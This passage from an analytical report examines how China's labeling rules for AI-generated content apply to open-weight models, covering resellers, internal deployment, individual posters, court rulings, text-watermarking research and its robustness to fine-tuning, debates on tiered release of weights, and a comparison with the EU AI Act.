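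Some companies resell access to other firms' models. One of the CAC's enforcement cases of 15 September concerned an API intermediary, a business that sits between customers and large models. HexCode (2026), in *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases*, listed it among four cases that companies should study, separately from the labeling case. It shows that regulators pay attention to the middle of the supply chain, but it is weak evidence on who has to label. Under the definition in Article 22, a reseller that offers generation to the public through its own API is a provider, even if it has never held a copy of the weights. It would then have to label the content it passes along, though the division of responsibilities would be as uncertain as it is between DeepSeek and its customers.

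### A company that uses the model internally

The 2023 exclusion most clearly benefits a company that runs Qwen only for its staff. The Han Kun lawyers thought the clause would relieve firms that wanted to use generative AI to work more efficiently but worried about compliance. Li and Xu likewise advise that purely internal deployment does not, for now, require filing or registration.

The 2022 Provisions leave a little doubt because they lack that exclusion. But they apply to "internet information services", and a tool on a closed office network is hard to describe as one. The company probably doesn't need to label drafts that it uses only internally.

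The company's duties begin when the output leaves the company. If its marketing department posts an AI-generated video on Douyin, the company becomes a user publishing on a platform and must declare that the video is AI-generated under Article 10 of the Labeling Measures. If it puts the same video on its own website, Article 10 does not clearly apply, because no platform is involved. The 2019 rules on audio and video may fill some of this gap. OCPL notes that they still apply where the Labeling Measures do not fully cover a case, but they do not cover text or still images.

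### A person who posts a home-made image

Someone who generates an image at home with an open model is not providing a service to anyone, so they don't have to write a metadata record or print "AI生成" in the corner.

Anyone who posts to Xiaohongshu an image they made with an open model must declare it as AI-generated and use the platform's labeling function. Article 10 applies to anyone who publishes AI-generated content on such a platform, regardless of how they made it, so the rules cover the output of open models once it is posted. In practice, compliance depends on the uploader's honesty or the platform's detection, since the image may never have had a metadata record. According to OCPL, Xiaohongshu warns that it will limit the reach of undeclared AI content and may suspend or ban accounts for repeated or severe violations.

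Failing to disclose that content is AI-generated can also count against the user in court. China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) describes a March ruling in Beijing against a user who made AI-generated videos about a dead livestreamer.

 

The videos falsely claimed that the host had relied on pills and alcohol to work and had been pressured into 15-hour streams. The host's agency sued over the damage to its reputation, and the court ordered the defendant to apologize and pay compensation. It held that users must check AI-generated content before publishing it, and noted that the defendant had neither labeled the videos nor cited sources. Because the case centered on the falsehoods, the ruling doesn't show that a missing label alone would create liability. The court's reasoning, as China Daily reported it, didn't depend on whether the user had run the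 model privately or through a website.

Scholars differ on how far the duty to label should extend. 刘承韪 and 马瑞聪 (2025), in *生成式人工智能使用者注意义务的规范来源*, argue that a general private-law duty to avoid endangering others normally requires users to label and check results. On that view, a person could have a duty to label even where Article 10 does not apply. *Review and Positioning of AIGC Labeling Obligations* warns against extending the labeling duty too far in infringement disputes.

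### A site that hosts add-ons

Many users of open image models adapt them with LoRA (low-rank adaptation) files, small sets of adjustments that steer a model toward a particular character or style. A copyright case in Hangzhou concerned a website built around these files. According to Li and Xu, its operator built the site on the open model Stable Diffusion and let users train LoRA files on their own pictures and generate new images. Some users produced images of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, and the company with exclusive rights to license the character sued.

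The Hangzhou Internet Court found that the operator had not infringed directly, because it took no part in users' uploading and sharing and had no common intent with them. The court held it liable for contributory infringement because it had failed to take reasonable care. Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation* gives as reasons that the operator served end users directly at the application layer, had modified the open model for specific uses and had profited from the results. The court treated the operator as a generative AI service provider under the 2022 Provisions and the 2023 Interim Measures.

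That classification matters for labeling because a site that generates images for its users must add both labels, whoever trained the underlying model. If users also publish their images there, the site has a distribution platform's duty to check them. Modification and profit, which Just Security regards as the key factors, affected how much care the court expected over copyright. The labeling rules don't consider either factor, so a free site running an unmodified model would also have to label its images.

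A site that only offers LoRA files for download is in much the same position as a publisher of weights, because the images are generated on someone else's machine. The court did not have to rule on such a site. Its emphasis on commercial benefit suggests that a site earning money from LoRA files made to imitate real people could face liability on other grounds, but the labeling articles would still apply only to output the site itself had generated.

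### A foreign host with no users in China

China's rules do not require a company in Germany that runs Qwen for German customers to label its output. The Interim Measures cover services to the public in mainland China. The 2022 Provisions are also limited to the mainland, although the English translation omits this. Article 2 of the official Chinese text from 国家网信办 applies to those who use deep synthesis technology to provide internet information services within the territory of the People's Republic.

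The answer is less clear if the host starts to attract mainland users. Norton Rose Fulbright thought the draft Labeling Measures would probably cover foreign providers that target the mainland public. Sun and Zeng read the 2023 draft more broadly, as covering any service the mainland public can access. A host that neither advertises in China nor blocks Chinese visitors would be covered under the second reading but might not be under the first. The consequences would probably be technical rather than financial, since Article 20 of the Interim Measures tells the CAC to notify other bodies to take "technical measures" against non-compliant services from abroad, which in practice can mean blocking them.

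It is also unclear whether the rules cover the reverse arrangement, in which a company in China runs a model on Chinese servers only for customers abroad. The Interim Measures exclude it because it does not serve the mainland public. The 2022 Provisions refer to providing services within the territory, which could mean where the company operates or where its users are. OCPL takes the more lenient view and treats ByteDance's overseas service Seedance 2.0 as outside the Chinese rules.

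## What analysts say about labeling and open models

Debates about open models and labeling tend to mix three questions: whether open release defeats labeling, whether developers could build a label into the weights, and whether China should restrict the release of weights. Most policy writing from 2026 is about the third question and seldom mentions labels.

### Does open release defeat labeling?

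One argument that open models don't undermine the labeling rules is that a fake picture misleads nobody until it is shared. To reach a large audience in China, it has to pass through a platform, which can add a notice even if the file has no metadata record.

Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher on Chinese technology policy, makes a related argument about political control rather than labels. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), he doubts that open models will threaten Communist Party rule. Anyone who wants to reach many people in China has to go through several layers of identity verification and surveillance, so the authorities could probably trace them. Hosted AI services are subject to detailed rules on censorship and monitoring. Developers also build some political discipline into the weights before release, and the most capable models can need hardware costing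 millions of dollars.

Only part of this applies to labels. Identity checks help the police find whoever posted a fake once somebody has noticed it, but they don't help the platform recognize it as fake. Hardware costs matter much less for image models, many of which run on a home computer, than for the largest language models. A model that avoids forbidden political topics can still produce an unlabeled picture of an earthquake that never happened.

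Zhang Ben and Li Mengqi (2026) argue in *Dual-Track Labeling Regulation and Institutional Refinement for Generative Artificial Intelligence* that the rules put duties in the wrong places. Model developers do not have to build in an interface for labeling, while platforms must validate metadata in incompatible formats, which strains the smaller ones. Zhang and Li would require developers to supply ready-made interfaces for implicit labels in every medium, along with automatic integrity checks. Platforms would focus on visible tags and respond to reported problems.

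Supplying a labeling tool with an open model would mostly help people who want to comply. A small company that runs Qwen for its customers wouldn't have to find its own tool, but a deployer who doesn't want labels could leave it unused. Relying on reports would also weaken the check at publication, which is the only check left for a file that never had a record.

So checks at publication work for open models mainly when uploaders are honest, because detectors make too many errors to catch the rest reliably.

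### Could developers build the label into the weights?

The serving software adds the visible notice and the metadata record, but developers might be able to put a digital watermark in the model's weights. Most of the research is on text, where there are two ways to add a watermark.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. A generation-time watermark changes how the token is picked. In a common scheme, a secret key and the previous token determine which tokens count as "green", and the software raises their scores. A detector that has the key counts the green tokens in a text.

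Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green, those tokens together have a 25% chance of being next, and the software adds 2 to each of their scores. This multiplies their weight relative to the other tokens by e², or about 7.4, so the green share becomes

7.4 × 0.25 / (7.4 × 0.25 + 0.75) ≈ 71%.

The expected number of green tokens in 200 is about 50 for ordinary text and about 142 for this text. The real gap is smaller because at many steps only one token fits, so the extra score changes little.

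The software that runs the model adds this kind of watermark, so downloaded weights don't include it. A watermark for open models has to change the weights so that ordinary software produces marked text. One method, distillation, trains a copy of the model to imitate the watermarked original's output probabilities. Another, GaussMark, adds small secret random numbers to some of the weights and later tests whether a text shows their influence.

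People routinely modify open models. They quantize them (store the weights at lower precision) to save memory, fine-tune them with further training on a subject, or merge the weights of two models to combine their capabilities. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that developers have built more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If a watermark disappeared in these derivatives, much of what people generate with Qwen would be unmarked.

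Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, tested this systematically. They put five kinds of watermark into Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, modified the marked models in common ways, and had each version write 100 passages of 200 tokens. They then measured how many passages the detector recognized when they set it to flag 5% of unmarked text by mistake. The results for two of the methods were as follows:

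| Version of the model | Distilled watermark | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 99% | 99% |
| Quantized to 4 bits | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Merged equally with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Fully fine-tuned on general web text | 35% | 48% |

Quantization does little harm to the watermarks because it is meant to preserve the model's behavior. Fine-tuning is meant to change that behavior, and all five watermarks fell below 50% after a short round of full fine-tuning on web text. Fine-tuning on mathematics did less damage when the team tested general prose, but the signal faded faster in mathematical text. Each test used 100 passages, so differences of a few points mean little, but these drops are far larger.

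In an experiment on a GPT-2 model, the same team improved detection by training the watermark on about 9 billion tokens instead of 40 million. After a longer round of fine-tuning on web text, the detector recognized 63% of passages instead of 47%, at a stricter setting that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked text. Training a large modern model this way would be expensive.

Newer watermarks survive merging better, but fine-tuning can still weaken them. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, simulated a merge at every training step so that the model would learn a watermark that survives merging. This raised detection by 25 percentage points on average, and by as much as 51, with one common merging method. The approach also worked on a small Qwen model. But when they fine-tuned a watermarked model on a particular subject, detection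 in that subject fell from about 98% to between 15% and 25%.

*OpenStamp* (2026) introduced a watermark in the model's final layer that survived fine-tuning better than earlier methods, though fine-tuning still weakened it. In November, Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard tested it on two models in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (2026). The detection rate was still 86–95% after 8-bit quantization or the removal of 30% of the weights, but after light fine-tuning it was 29% on one model and 12% on the other. These figures are not directly comparable with the table above because the passages were only 64 tokens long, and shorter passages are harder to test for a watermark.

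Even a durable watermark would do only part of what China's mandatory label does, because it could show that a text came from Qwen but not who ran the model. Checking for a watermark would also be harder than reading metadata. OpenStamp's detector compares a text against both the marked model and an unmarked version that the developer keeps private, so a platform would need help from every developer whose models it wanted to recognize. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a platform that checked a million human-written posts would wrongly flag about 10,000.

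A mark in the weights could still give platforms a useful clue about files that have no record, especially those generated by unmodified or quantized copies of the model. But these experiments cover only text, so they provide no direct evidence about image or video models, whose output accounts for many of the cases that worry regulators.

### Should China restrict the release of weights?

Developers cannot recall weights once they are public, and neither they nor regulators can track every modified copy. Several Chinese scholars therefore want rules that depend on how dangerous a model is. Cheung and Wang describe the main proposals in an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a US research organization.

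Chen Bing of Nankai University presented a three-tier scheme in May 2026 at a roundtable held by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court. Developers would only have to file basic, general-purpose technology with the regulator. Frontier technology would be subject to a security assessment and export controls. Developers would in principle keep core technology related to national security closed, or open it only within strict limits.

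Huang Li proposes a negative list of what developers may not release. It would bar them from publishing weights that could help people find vulnerabilities in computer systems or work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons.

Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law and Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences also favor regulation that varies with the category and level of risk. Zhou led the drafting of a Model Law on Artificial Intelligence, an academic proposal, not an official bill. In Cheung and Wang's account, all four scholars are concerned with release, not content labels.

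Others stress the downsides of restrictions. According to the newsletter China Policy, Fu Hongyu of the Alibaba Research Institute wants lighter rules for open-source AI, with responsibility divided by risk among developers, deployers, platforms and users. Alibaba publishes Qwen, so it has an interest in this approach, but Fu's division of roles fits the fact that a developer doesn't control what others do with its weights. Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei's *From Open-Source Code to Open Weights* (2026) describes openness as a strategy that helps China offset its shortage of computing power and adapt its own chips to leading models.

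Cheung and Wang conclude that Beijing is converging on a tiered approach. They cite the scholars' proposals and a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, which explained the idea to a general audience in July. They also cite meetings where the Ministry of Commerce discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. This is good evidence that Beijing is interested, but they acknowledge that tiering had not reached legislation by mid-August.

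Webster considers the balance between openness and control undecided. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for openness as well as security and control, and Webster thinks it is a mistake to treat the call for openness as a promise that open releases will continue whatever the risk. He expects officials to step in only if they see risks that outweigh the economic and reputational benefits and that they can't reduce in other ways, such as filtering the training data. His reading fits the evidence better than a prediction in either direction, since the government has not publicly committed to either unlimited release or a ban.

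The main official text since then is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which the national cybersecurity standards committee published on 14 September under the CAC's guidance. It notes that users may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that developers cannot repair every copy at once. It also criticizes closed models because outsiders can hardly audit their safeguards. The framework grades risk by factors such as where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it is deployed. This grading resembles the scholars' tiers, but it covers AI risks in general and does not set up licensing for weights.

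The framework is nonbinding guidance. In a CCTV interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the presenter said that it identifies forbidden conduct in downloading and using open models. Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, explained that regulators can still use it to judge companies. No binding rule that sorts open releases into tiers appears to have followed by early December.

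According to China Policy, the authorities can already penalize sites that host open models if they fail to verify users' identities or promptly remove problematic models and datasets. These controls affect where people can get a model inside China, but don't require the model to label anything.

DeepSeek has since adopted its own tiers. Its policy of 3 December covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open model and with leading closed ones. It can release a model weaker than the strongest open one under standard procedures. A model that matches or beats the strongest open one needs further analysis and an ethics committee's approval, and one that reaches the level of the leading closed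 models must also show a safety margin, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains.

Before releasing a model, DeepSeek tests it without the filters on its servers, because those filters don't come with the weights. The labeling step doesn't come with the weights either, but missing labels are not one of the policy's four risk areas.

Tiers of this kind would therefore do little for labeling. A modest image generator can't help anyone build a weapon and would fall into the lowest tier, yet it can produce a convincing photograph of a disaster. Regulators could require developers to include a labeling interface when they file such a model. This would combine Chen's lowest tier with Zhang and Li's proposal, but neither Chen nor Zhang and Li suggest it.

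### The EU's approach

Under the EU's AI Act, the duty to mark AI-generated output comes with supplying a system, even free of charge, whereas under China's rules it comes with running a service. Article 2 exempts many free and open-source AI systems from the Act, but not from the transparency duties in Article 50. These require providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format where technically feasible. A developer who offers a complete image generator for download in the EU must therefore build in the marking.

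The difference is smaller for weights alone. The EU AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which needs further components such as a user interface, and Article 50 applies to systems. Someone who publishes only weights can argue that the duty falls on whoever builds a system around them.
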